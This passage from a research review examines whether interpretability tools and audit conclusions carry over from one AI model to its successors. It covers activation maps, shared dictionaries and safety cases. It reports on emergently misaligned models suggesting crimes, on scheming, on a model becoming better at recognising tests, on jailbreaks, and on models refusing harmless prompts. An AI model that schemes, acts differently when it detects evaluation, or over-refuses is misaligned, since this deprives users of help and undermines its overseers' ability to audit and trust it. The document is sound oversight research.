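The 5,400 ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, but the map fitted on them recovered only 16 percent of the ARC effect. The correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer, and the map was fitted only on questions. The map's training prompts therefore had to produce the kind of activations that the tool distinguishes, not just match the topic.

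Armstrong and colleagues turned this into a score that an auditor can compute without labels from the target. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the source's and target's activations, one row per prompt, with the averages subtracted. The ridge map is

$$W = \left(X^\top X + \lambda I\right)^{-1} X^\top Y,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A tool $\delta$, such as the difference between two averages, becomes $\delta W$ in the target. The coverage score is

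$$c = \frac{\left\|\delta\left(X^\top X + \lambda I\right)^{-1} X^\top X\right\|}{\|\delta\|}.$$

This is the share of the tool's length that remains after fitting the same regression from the source to itself. A perfect map would leave the tool unchanged, so any part that is lost is one the prompts don't cover. The regression keeps a fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$ of the tool's component along a direction in which the activations have a sum of squares $s$.

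Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and the tool is (0.6, 0.8). The ordinary prompts vary widely along the first coordinate, with $s = 99$, and not at all along the second. The regression keeps 0.99 of the tool's first component and none of its second, so $c$ is 0.59 and most of the tool is not carried to the target. If a few added prompts give the second coordinate $s = 9$, the regression keeps 0.9 of that component and $c$ rises to 0.93.

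If the two models correspond linearly on the prompts in question, the angle $\theta$ between the expected carried tool and the target's own satisfies

$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2},$$

where $\kappa$ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. For refusal, average coverage was 0.88 with ordinary questions and 0.995 with the full set of extra prompts. In the best case, $\kappa = 1$, these values limit the error to 28 and 6 degrees.

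Across more than 16,000 runs, coverage had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with recovery for refusal and correctness, and 0.45 with the results for sentiment. Refusal runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99 percent on average, while those below 0.8 recovered 4 percent. An auditor can use coverage to detect inadequate prompts, but not to choose a source model. Among refusal runs with the same ordinary questions, coverage barely correlated with recovery, because $\kappa$ differs from pair to pair.

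Coverage also explains an earlier negative result. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026), by three of the same researchers, reported that maps fitted on one kind of reasoning failed on another in all 20 pairings of models. In the newer study, a map fitted on one domain explained 48 percent of the variance on new prompts from that domain but did worse on other domains than predicting the average activation. A single map fitted on all nine domains explained 47 percent overall. The models corresponded in every domain, and the earlier maps failed because they had to extrapolate to kinds of reasoning they weren't fitted on.

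A map fitted on eight domains still failed on the ninth, so using varied data doesn't remove the need to cover each domain. An auditor can collect harmful requests to carry over a refusal direction, but can't collect examples of a behaviour nobody has thought of. Activation maps are therefore suited to looking for known properties in a new model.

### Why other transfers failed

In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) studied four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the models often put code into answers to unrelated questions. For each model, Syed computed a "misalignment direction" by subtracting the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's. Removing this direction reduced the number of affected answers by 21 to 51 out of 115. In three of the four models, random directions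 of the same length had almost no effect.

Directions carried between families through ridge maps also reduced the number of affected answers, by 13 to 46 in six of twelve pairs. But all six pairs failed at least one control, because a random or otherwise irrelevant direction achieved at least half the reduction. Syed concludes that such directions can influence another model but can't correct a specific fault in it.

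This is weaker evidence against transfer than it seems, for two reasons. First, Syed's maps may have been poor, because Syed worked at the final layer with only 115 prompts. When Armstrong and colleagues fitted maps on 600 prompts across nine domains, the maps explained 27 percent of the variance at middle depth and 3 percent at the final layer. Second, the mapped directions were probably too long. In the fine-tuned Llama model, random directions of the same length as its own misalignment direction were harmless, but random directions of the same length as the mapped directions were not. A large enough push in any direction disrupts a model. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem by applying every direction at the same strength.

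Transfer also depends on whether the auditor wants to read a property or change it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two uses in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted maps on neutral Wikipedia text and carried tools for truthfulness and sentiment between all three models, which gave twelve cases. A steering vector is a shift in activations, so the map from the old model to the new one translates it. A probe is a scoring rule for the old model's activations, so it needs the map in the other direction:

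$$w_{\text{old}} \cdot \left(M_{\text{new}\to\text{old}}\,h_{\text{new}}\right) = \left(M_{\text{new}\to\text{old}}^\top w_{\text{old}}\right) \cdot h_{\text{new}}$$

The carried probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the AUROC above chance that the target's own probes achieved. The carried steering directions kept 44 to 93 percent of their effect, and less than the probes in 11 of the 12 cases. Part of this gap arises because AUROC flattens out near 1. When the researchers instead measured the separation between the two classes, the probes kept 65 to 79 percent, still more than the steering directions in nine of the 12 cases. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by criteria the researchers had set in advance, so the results show only a tendency in three models.

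Their maps explained 48 to 70 percent of the variance on neutral text but only 13 to 47 percent on text about the concepts. Better coverage might therefore improve steering more than probes, as it did for refusal. Syed's results also fit the idea that reading transfers more easily than steering. In 11 of the 12 pairs, the mapped directions distinguished fine-tuned from original activations with 72 to 93 percent accuracy, although some estimates were very uncertain.

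Directions for material that is rare in web text transfer badly, even between models in the same family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports experiments that carried directions for steering the output language between Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In the smaller model, its own direction for Bulgarian worked 31 percent of the time, while the one carried over from the larger model worked 1 percent of the time. For Czech, the rates were 42 and 2 percent. Languages that are common in web text transferred better, as one would expect if the map between the models was trained on more text in those languages.

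Some tests also provide little evidence about transfer because the target model's own directions have little effect. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) cites a study by Agarwal of 20 model pairs in which carried directions had a success rate of 71.0 percent, compared with 68.0 percent for the target's own directions and 65.7 percent for a baseline. The advantage of the carried directions was not statistically significant, and the target's own directions hardly beat the baseline either.

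### When is it worth carrying a probe?

An auditor needs access to the successor's activations to fit an activation map, and with that access they could also build a new tool in the successor. Armstrong and colleagues found that a refusal direction built in the target from the same 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts recovered 97 percent, about as much as the carried direction. This tool only needs prompts labelled as harmful or harmless, so carrying it over saves no labelling.

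Carrying the other tools reportedly reduced the labelling needed in the target model. The carried ARC direction worked about as well as one built from 25 labelled questions in the target. A sentiment probe carried with the help of 10 unlabelled reviews was 9 percentage points more accurate than one built from 10 labelled reviews. But whether an answer is correct or a review is positive doesn't depend on the model, so a developer who kept the old labelled prompts can use them to retrain the probe on the successor. On ARC, a direction built from 200 labelled questions recovered 109 percent, compared with 88 percent for the carried one.

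Carrying a probe makes more sense when the old labelled data are unavailable or the labels depend on the model. Sadeghi and Becker faced the second case when they built a probe for questions a model can't answer, because they had to collect six answers to each question from every model to label it. A carried probe kept 89 to 96 percent of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe, without needing new labels for training. Steering with a carried direction was again less reliable, producing 30 to 79 percent of the intended increase in "I don't know" answers to questions the model was unsure about.

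Transfer could save more work for tools that are much harder to build than a probe, such as a dictionary with tens of thousands of labelled features, but Armstrong and colleagues didn't test whether their maps carry dictionary features.

### One adapter for each model

Separate maps between 11 models require 110 regressions. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, instead connect each model to a common space of 3,072 dimensions. Every model has an encoder $E$ into the space and a decoder $D$ out of it, so one can translate from model $m$ to model $n$ without a map made for that pair:

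$$D_n(E_m(h_m)) \approx h_n$$

The researchers trained the space on four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon families, and then froze it. To add a fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, they trained only its encoder and decoder on unlabelled text. Existing tools keep working because nothing else changes. The encoder had to place each text near the average of the points where the first four models place it, and the decoder had to reconstruct OLMo's activations from the space. About 10,000 text positions were enough for this training.

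Probes trained in the common space worked well on OLMo, with an average AUROC of 0.959 over nine properties, compared with 0.966 on the original four models. The social bias probe was the weakest, at 0.853. When two models were given the same text, about 24 of the 32 active features in a sparse autoencoder trained in the same space were the same for both, whether or not OLMo was one of them.

Kim and colleagues report that this shared autoencoder retained 94 to 99 percent of the usefulness of one trained on each model separately. The scale again assigns 0 percent to zeroing out the layer, which inflates any autoencoder's score. The shared autoencoder raised the models' prediction loss by 0.19 to 0.40 nats, two to six times as much as the separately trained ones did.

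They also reused a natural-language autoencoder, a tool that describes activations in sentences, which other researchers had built for Qwen2.5-7B. They translated OLMo's activations into Qwen2.5-7B's coordinates and used the autoencoder to describe them. A classifier could identify the type of text from these descriptions 85 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for Qwen2.5-7B itself. An auditor who checked only the average might have missed that almost all of the loss came from sentiment, where the classifier recognised only 6 percent of the examples. The sentiment probe in the common space worked on OLMo, so the information was lost somewhere between the common space and the written description.

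These results come from models that passed a screening test. The researchers first fitted a ridge map from each of nine candidates to a Llama model, then checked whether the Llama activation closest to each mapped activation, out of 4,096, came from the same text. Four candidates succeeded at least 98 percent of the time. The researchers excluded the other five (Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-6B and Apertus-8B), which succeeded less than 5 percent of the time.

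Failing the screen shows that one kind of map doesn't work well for a model, but tools may still transfer to it. Armstrong and colleagues carried tools to and from Phi, Gemma and Mistral models, and Sadeghi and Becker did so with a larger Gemma 3 model. Their results seem to conflict with the screen's, but the screen is a harder test, because a map has to get most directions right to pick out one text among thousands, whereas a carried probe needs only one. The studies also scaled the activations differently.

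A common space of fixed width also loses more information from wide models. Mapping activations into the space and back preserved at least 98 percent of the variance in normalised activations for the four original models, 73 percent for OLMo, and 59 percent for Qwen3-14B. A frontier successor would probably need a wider space, and the developer would then have to rebuild the tools that depend on the old one.

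Whole computations transfer less reliably than readings. Kim and colleagues replaced the last token's activation in one model with a translated activation from another, and the receiving model still made its usual next-token prediction 72 to 88 percent of the time. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) describes an attempt to use one model's activations to help another answer questions. Accuracy stayed at about 9 percent after adding the mapped activations, and replacing the second model's own activations with them reduced it almost to zero.

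### Aligning a model with a labelled dictionary

Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) reuse labels directly in *Atlas-Alignment*. Their reference, which they call a concept atlas, is an existing public dictionary of about 16,000 labelled features for Gemma 2 2B. They ran 500,000 texts through Gemma and a new model, and kept the highest value of each feature or neuron in each text so that the models' tokenizers didn't have to match. They then used a method called orthogonal Procrustes to find the rotation that best aligned the two sets of values. To find "secrets and deception" in the new model, an auditor selects the atlas features with relevant labels and uses the rotation to translate them into a direction in that model.

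In a test with 100 randomly chosen atlas features, the translated directions ranked the right texts far better than chance but well short of perfectly. Their average precision was 0.36 to 0.49, compared with 0.046 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. A second test started from descriptions of 454 neurons in a Llama model and used the atlas to search for each neuron. The correct neuron was nearly always at the top of the list, but the test included only neurons with reliable descriptions.

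Ordinary linear regression almost completely failed the second test, and it got worse with more data. Armstrong and colleagues succeeded with a form of regression, but they mapped between two residual streams and chose the penalty by testing on held-out prompts, whereas Puri and colleagues mapped neurons to thousands of mostly inactive features. A map that works for carrying a probe may therefore be a poor choice for carrying labels.

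### Attaching a model to a frozen dictionary

*SharedSAE* describes a dictionary built to be shared from the start. Its creators trained it on four base models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. As in a crosscoder, each model has its own encoder and decoder for one shared list of features. They attach a new model as follows:

1. They run the new model and the original four on the same text and align the tokens.
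2. For each piece of text, the original models jointly choose 128 features. Each model's feature strengths count equally, so a model with large activations can't dominate.
3. They train an encoder and decoder for the new model to rebuild its activations from those features. Nothing belonging to the original models changes, so the features keep their numbers and labels.
4. Half the time, the new model chooses the features itself, so that an auditor can later use it without running the others.

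The last step raised the explained variance for Qwen3.5-2B, used alone, from 43 to 97 percent of what a dictionary trained specifically for it achieved. Qwen3.5-2B is the strongest test of a new architecture, because three quarters of its blocks use linear attention, which none of the original models have. An instruction-tuned Llama model and Hunyuan-1.8B, whose developer made none of the original four models, did about as well as their dedicated dictionaries.

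The creators also compared their method with linear alignment in the style of Atlas-Alignment. They trained a dictionary on three of the models and then attached Gemma 3. Their method reached 98 percent of the variance explained by a dedicated dictionary, compared with 69 percent for linear alignment. Under linear alignment, Gemma's features still rose and fell largely in step with those of the other models, with a typical correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.79 for their method. Linear alignment takes less compute and may be good enough for finding a concept, but it leaves more of the new model undescribed.

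Most features in both shared and single-model dictionaries had no label that an auditor could rely on without further checks. An automatic test scored each label for clarity, roughly how well it lets one predict what activates the feature. Only 10.6 percent of labels in the shared dictionary reached the threshold of 0.9, compared with 4 to 10 percent in dictionaries made for single models, so sharing did not cause the low scores.

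The clear labels did transfer. For features whose label passed in at least one of the four models, average clarity across all four was 0.85. That average includes the model in which the label passed, so the figure for the others is probably a little lower. There is much less evidence for models attached later. Six selected features responded to the same kinds of text in three attached models, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.99.

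If a feature has no clear label, an auditor could instead reuse the tool that writes labels. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains such a tool on a 27-billion-parameter model to turn a feature's direction into a description. It then uses small adapters to translate features from models with 1 and 4 billion parameters into the larger model's coordinates. For the smallest model, the resulting descriptions were better than those from a labelling tool trained specifically for that model.

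The shared features agreed less in what they do than in what they respond to. *SharedSAE* also scores each labelled feature on how well it reflects the input and how much it influences the output. Between models, the average correlation was 0.52 for the input score and 0.48 for the output score, so a feature's influence in one model accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in its influence in another. In steering tests, many shared features moved all four models towards the same concept, but those that only detect particular tokens had no effect. This fits Wu and Che's view that auditors can reuse a feature's meaning but must measure its effect again in each model.

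## When does an old audit conclusion stop holding?

Suppose auditors of a predecessor concluded that a feature for villainous characters is active when the model writes fiction but not when it gives advice. The developer then trains a successor, and the auditors want to keep that conclusion without repeating the work behind it. They can do so only if three things are true:

1. The old audit was right about the predecessor.
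2. The comparison between the two models missed no change that matters.
3. The parts that did not change still do the same job in the successor.

Auditors can use a probe or dictionary that still works on the successor to check these conditions, but the fact that it works doesn't mean the conditions are met. Conclusions about a specific part of the model are also easier to inherit than conclusions about the whole model. If an audit concluded that "this feature drives refusals of medical questions," auditors can test that feature again in the successor. But a change anywhere in the model could make "the model has no hidden objective" false, so auditors who inherit that conclusion rely heavily on the comparison having missed nothing.

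### Was the old audit right?

A developer's safety conclusion can be much broader than the evidence for it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines a safety case that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a safety case as needing a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. It reasoned that scheming on that scale would require both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation, and that the model had done poorly on tests of these abilities.

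Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case. They challenged the idea that severe harm requires great stealth, because ordinary accidents have caused it without any. In 2012, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Although this was an accident rather than sabotage, it shows that a single bad change can cause severe harm. The reviewers also judged that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the tested tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment.

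The case rested on behavioural tests, but interpretability auditors can also claim more than their evidence supports. If the next auditors reuse the conclusion "the model cannot scheme" without the evidence behind it, they repeat a weakly supported claim. They should instead carry forward the narrow finding and the test conditions.

Old conclusions about individual features also need rechecking. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a search for features that control translation in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. Of the 22 features that appeared in all four settings searched, only one per model improved translation when amplified and harmed it by a similar amount when removed. If an old audit selected features because they recurred, many of its claims about what those features do may have been wrong from the start.

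### How missed changes accumulate

Suppose each new version brings two concerning changes, and a comparison with the previous version finds each one with a probability of 90 percent. If nothing removes the missed changes, the expected number after five versions is

$$5 \times 2 \times (1 - 0.9) = 1.$$

If each of ten successive version comparisons has an independent 10 percent chance of missing a change, the chance of at least one miss is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65 percent. Later comparisons with the immediate predecessor won't reveal a missed change, because both versions contain it. For example, a change that auditors miss between versions 1 and 2 won't appear as a difference between versions 2 and 3.

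Nobody knows the detection rate for ordinary releases. In the test on ten narrowly fine-tuned models, Delta-Crosscoder found all ten planted behaviours, while a crosscoder with designated shared features found six. At a 60 percent detection rate, the expected number of misses after five versions would be four.

Comparing each version only with the one before it can also miss gradual change. Suppose auditors re-examine a feature only if its average activity has changed by at least 20 percent since the last version. A feature that becomes 15 percent more active with each version never reaches that cut-off, but after five versions it is about twice as active as at the start.

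Auditors can catch this drift by also comparing each release with a fixed reference, such as the last version that was fully audited. In this example, the feature would pass the cut-off at the second version, when it is 32 percent more active than in the reference. A fixed reference also gives auditors another chance to find changes they missed. If each comparison independently had a 90 percent chance of catching a change, the expected number of undetected changes after five versions would fall from 1 to about 0.02, and nearly all of these would come from the newest version.

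Repeated comparisons are not independent, though, because the same method will probably miss a change every time if the dictionary has no feature for it or if the feature's label sounds harmless. If all the misses were of this kind, the expected number would stay at 1.

An older reference also makes each comparison harder. Harmless differences accumulate along with the concerning ones, and after a change of architecture auditors can no longer subtract one model's activations from the other's. It therefore makes sense to use the immediate predecessor to produce a short list of recent changes and the older reference to find what that list leaves out. There is some evidence that an old reference can work. Agents using the activation difference lens identified false facts about as well when the reference was a base model from before chat training as when it was a more recent model.

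A developer could also train a control version of a release without the data it is worried about and compare the two, which an outside auditor usually can't do. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) made a similar comparison between a model trained on harmful examples and one trained on harmless examples from the same subject area. Changes that come merely from training on that subject appear in both models and cancel out.

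Comparing versions does not reveal flaws that the reference already had. To find those, auditors need to repeat the full audit on the new model itself from time to time. In the example above, with a full audit after every third version, an average of 0.6 missed changes would accumulate before each audit. If auditors caught 90 percent of them, 0.06 would remain. But to catch what the comparisons missed, they need to train a new dictionary, write new labels and use some different methods.

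### Old features in new roles

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) describe a clear case of old features causing new behaviour. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more broadly. The researchers trained versions of GPT-4o to write insecure code or to give bad advice on subjects such as health and car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

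The researchers used one sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features for all of these models instead of training a new dictionary for each. They had trained it on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data. They used 44 prompts that can bring out misaligned answers to compare feature activity before and after fine-tuning. They then took the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most, steered with each one, and kept the ten that controlled the misbehaviour most strongly.

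The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining text, it was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. The feature and its effect were therefore already present in the original model, and fine-tuning changed how active the feature was on ordinary requests.

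If a feature exists in both models but activates in different contexts in the successor, a list of features exclusive to the successor would leave it out. Even if the predecessor's auditors labelled the feature correctly, their findings about when it was active may not hold for the successor.

A feature's activity can also rise before a behavioural test shows anything wrong. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, the toxic-persona feature became substantially more active with 5 percent bad examples, while the misalignment score was still zero. Mild misalignment appeared at 25 percent bad examples for health advice and 75 percent for code. This makes the feature a useful early warning, but auditors would still have to decide whether a model is unsafe if the feature is more active but no misbehaviour is visible.

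Wang and colleagues consider their audit relatively easy because they already knew about the misbehaviour, could reproduce it readily, and compared models before and after a brief round of fine-tuning. They also repeated the ranking without the 44 prompts, using only the fine-tuning data, and the toxic-persona feature and three features for sarcasm were still among the 100 whose activity rose most. But Wang and colleagues did not test whether auditors could identify which of those 100 matter without knowing what misbehaviour to look for.

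Auditors might be able to choose in advance which directions to monitor. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted a set of persona directions before training any misaligned model, then used interventions to test their role in the misbehaviour. An auditor could do the same in a predecessor and measure those directions in every later version.

Steering the original GPT-4o would have shown what the toxic-persona feature could do, but in other cases, tests on the predecessor don't reveal what a direction can do in the successor. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B that causes backtracking in the reasoning model DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into that base model. Steering with this direction made the reasoning model go back on its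 reasoning more often but did not have this effect on the base model. An earlier audit could have correctly recorded that the direction did not cause backtracking in the base model, and that conclusion would still have been wrong for the successor.

### Features that are shared but not the same

A high proportion of shared features is weak evidence that old conclusions still hold. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* compares six methods for training a model on human preferences, using three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. It uses a crosscoder to sort the shared features into four groups. A preserved feature has a decoder vector of similar length and direction in the original and trained models. An amplified feature has a longer vector in the trained model, an attenuated feature has a shorter one, and a redirected feature has one that points in a different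 direction.

The two methods that left the most features shared, KTO and ORPO, had opposite effects. KTO learns from single responses marked as good or bad, while ORPO learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. A probe separated preferred from rejected responses better after KTO than before, but worse after ORPO in the Llama and Qwen models. ORPO also weakened many of the shared features. The Llama model's average score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten, fell from 6.33 to 2.12 after ORPO but only to 6.31 after KTO.

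Any ordinary test would have caught a collapse that large, so the study doesn't show that auditors need a crosscoder to find such damage. Its feature-level evidence is also limited, because the researchers trained each sparse autoencoder on only 200,000 tokens, where other studies used hundreds of millions, and did not test which features cause the changes. The four groups still help auditors set priorities. Auditors can start with conclusions that depend on amplified, attenuated or redirected features. But they can't skip those that depend on preserved features, because a model may learn to use a feature differently without changing its direction.

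### Similar behaviour from different mechanisms

A developer that changes its post-training method may also change how the model refuses harmful requests. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, a method that added written reasoning before each decision, and ORPO. They looked for the components responsible for refusal using activation patching, which copies a component's activation from one prompt into the model's run on another and measures how much the tendency to refuse changes.

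In the Llama model, the most important component after plain fine-tuning was a single attention head in layer 30, which suppressed refusal. After fine-tuning with written reasoning, the most important component was the MLP in layer 31, which promoted refusal. After ORPO, several MLPs shared the effect. An auditor who had learned to monitor that attention head would have monitored the wrong component in the other two models.

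The Qwen models show why comparing test scores isn't enough. Jailbreak prompts succeeded 35 percent of the time after plain fine-tuning and 37 percent after fine-tuning with reasoning, a difference within the margin of error. But the late MLPs promoted refusal in the first model, while the MLP in layer 31 strongly suppressed it in the second. The two models did score differently on other tests. The first refused 62 percent of harmless prompts that sound alarming, and the second refused 24 percent.

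Fixes don't always carry over between versions. Steering towards refusal at the most effective layers cut the jailbreak success rate by about 19 percentage points in the Gemma model trained with reasoning, but by only 8 points in the one trained without it. In the Llama models, strong steering reduced accuracy on general-knowledge questions to between 0 and 4 percent.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the models inherit their concepts of harm from pretraining, because patching even the first layer affected refusal in nearly every case. This is weak evidence, since activations that early may reflect little more than the words of the prompt. Their suggestion does fit the earlier finding that chat training preserves a base model's truth direction but changes its refusal direction. If they are right, auditors could keep more of what they know about how a model recognises harm than about how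 it refuses.

The study compares models trained in parallel from the same base, not successive releases. The ORPO models were trained on about 11,000 prompts instead of 20,000, so the training method may not explain all the differences. In two of the Gemma models, the ranking of components changed considerably when the researchers resampled the prompts. A conclusion about which component matters most may therefore depend on the prompts sampled, even for the model originally audited.

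### Shared information that a model barely uses

When the developer pretrains the successor from scratch, auditors may find the same information in both models even though neither relies on it. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. They trained a probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly. When they used the probe to predict whether another model would answer correctly, it was right 66 percent of the time.

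The researchers then removed the directions the probe relied on. This changed 1.5 percent of answers on the five problems that all 14 models in the main group had solved, and 5.5 percent on the 224 problems that at least ten models had solved. They conclude that the models share information about correctness but hardly use it to choose an answer.

The result is less striking than it sounds. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9 percent of the time, so the probe had found little shared information to remove. There is also no reason to expect a signal that predicts whether an answer will be right to be what produces the answer. Still, a deception probe can likewise detect deception in both the predecessor and the successor without either model using the information when it deceives.

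Usama and Chang also infer that findings about how a model processes its input should carry over to other architectures, while findings about reasoning in late layers probably won't. They base this on the similarity of the models' activations, which was high in the layers before a probe could detect correctness (a CKA of 0.875) and much lower afterwards (0.274). The low similarity in late layers is a good reason for caution, but the high similarity in early layers doesn't justify much confidence, because in another of their tests untrained models with random weights had a higher CKA (0.864) than the trained ones (0.612).

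### Testing a part again

Since neither similarity nor test scores show whether a part still does its old job, auditors have to test it in the successor. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes a way to do this when the successor is a fine-tuned copy. The researchers run both models on the same text, replace the outputs of selected attention heads in the fine-tuned model with those from the original, and calculate

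$$D = S_M - S_{B \to M}.$$

Here $S_M$ is how strongly the fine-tuned model prefers a misaligned response to an aligned one, and $S_{B \to M}$ is the same preference after the replacement. If the preference falls from 2.0 to 0.5, $D$ is 1.5, and the replaced heads account for a large part of the misaligned behaviour. If $D$ is near zero, the replacement makes little difference to this behaviour. The researchers run the same test on a random set of heads from the same layers to check that the effect doesn't come simply from disrupting the model.

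Auditors can't swap outputs directly between separately trained models because the coordinates differ, so they have to steer or remove the feature in each model and compare the results. They should expect differences, since in *SharedSAE* the median agreement between a shared feature's effects in different models was only 0.19, compared with 0 for mismatched features.

These tests also have to include situations where the part used to be inactive. Auditors who repeat only the old audit's prompts could confirm that the villain feature still works in fiction but miss that it is now active when the model gives advice.

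### Keeping the argument up to date

Safety cases face a similar problem because a case written for one version of a system has to remain valid through later updates. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for the claim that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer shows that it followed a formal change procedure, that the new version is not significantly worse than the old one on safety benchmarks, and that safety indicators monitored over time stay within preset limits. The argument also includes a record of who rechecked and approved the updated case.

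The benchmark comparison is the weakest part. A test with too few prompts can fail to find a significant decline even when there is one. With 200 separate prompts per version, a fall in correct refusals from 95 to 92 percent would not be statistically significant. Small declines can also add up, as missed changes do. If each version is allowed to score one percentage point lower than the last, five updates can lower the rate of correct refusals by five points without any comparison failing. Comparing each version with a fixed reference would help here too.

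Lee and colleagues also discuss arguing by analogy, in which a developer justifies a new system by its similarity to one already checked. They warn that such arguments weaken as the two systems' architectures or uses diverge. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows a version of this argument. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code can skip independent external evaluation if they show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, based partly on comparable benchmark results. Benchmark results alone would not justify applying a conclusion about one model's internals to another, as the two Qwen models show.

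A safety case also needs a clear point at which it expires. Google DeepMind's scheming case covered "immediate successors" within four months, but Barrett and colleagues object that it did not tie this limit to a measurable criterion. They note that developers are meanwhile trying to improve abilities that the case assumes are weak, such as situational awareness, because these also make a model more useful. They recommend that a safety case list the events that require a new evaluation, such as a model update, a jump in capabilities or a new use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives a stricter example, in which the case lasts three months. If the company replaces the underlying model, even with the next minor version, the system loses permission to merge code until the company revalidates it.

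Some audit conclusions stop holding even if the model stays the same. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) points out that people may discover new jailbreaks, or other steps towards causing harm may become easier. A conclusion that a model's refusals are strong enough depends on how people attack them as well as on the model's internals.

Developers can record what each claim depends on, so that they don't have to redo the whole safety case after every change. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends linking each part of a safety case to the hazard analysis behind it, so that the developer can see which parts to revise when the system or its surroundings change. Auditors could do the same for interpretability findings. The entry for the villain feature would list the model version, the feature, the texts on which it was active and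 inactive, and the effect of steering with it. If the feature became more active in advice, or steering with it had a new effect, the auditors would know which conclusion to withdraw.

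## What do developers re-examine when they release a new version?

At each release, developers retest the model's behaviour and compare the new version's scores with those of earlier versions. Published comparisons of model internals are rarer, and most compare two stages in the training of one model. Both kinds of comparison appear in system cards, the documents in which developers describe their pre-release tests.

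### Feature changes during Claude Sonnet 4.5's training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the company's first to include tests of a model's internals. Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one snapshot from post-training. They checked that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots, then used it to compare an early post-training snapshot with the final model. They ranked features separately for each of several sets of text, by how much the features' average activity had risen. The table shows the top three features for six of these sets.

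| Text | Largest increase | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | Fake or suspicious content | Refusals and cautious language | Word fragments |
| Blackmail scenarios | Machine-generated text | Rationalism and AI safety | Formal text and conversation formatting |
| Research sabotage | Fake or suspicious content | Document formatting | Numbers in business documents |
| Financial crimes | Sexual roleplay | Requests for harmful instructions | Fake or suspicious content |
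| Sycophancy test | Technical explanations | Helpful assistant replies | Start of a user's question |
| Ordinary chat questions | Start of a user's question | Colon that opens the user's turn | Mathematical fragments |

The first four sets are artificial situations that tempt a model to misbehave. In all of them, features for fake or machine-made text were among the ten that rose most, which suggests that the model had become better at recognising tests. The synthetic honeypots are the best evidence, because the researchers measured features only on the prompts. In the other three sets they also measured features on the model's replies, so the model's own remarks about being tested could have activated them. But Anthropic had trained the model on scenarios very similar to the synthetic honeypots, so the effect might be weaker on unfamiliar tests.

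Some features became less active. On the honeypots, the most notable were a feature for mystical, often harmful AI personas and one for jailbreak attempts that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic interprets these drops as a sign that the model's alignment really had improved. On questions about the model's opinions, the activity of a feature for AI self-reflection fell most, so post-training may have made the model less willing to reflect on itself.

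The search found no features for deception or secrecy, but Anthropic calls the experiments "far from airtight". A dictionary can lack the relevant feature, and averaging over all tokens can hide a feature that becomes active on only a few. The table also shows that an auditor looking for signs of sabotage in such a ranking has to read past a lot of irrelevant material, including document formatting and business figures.

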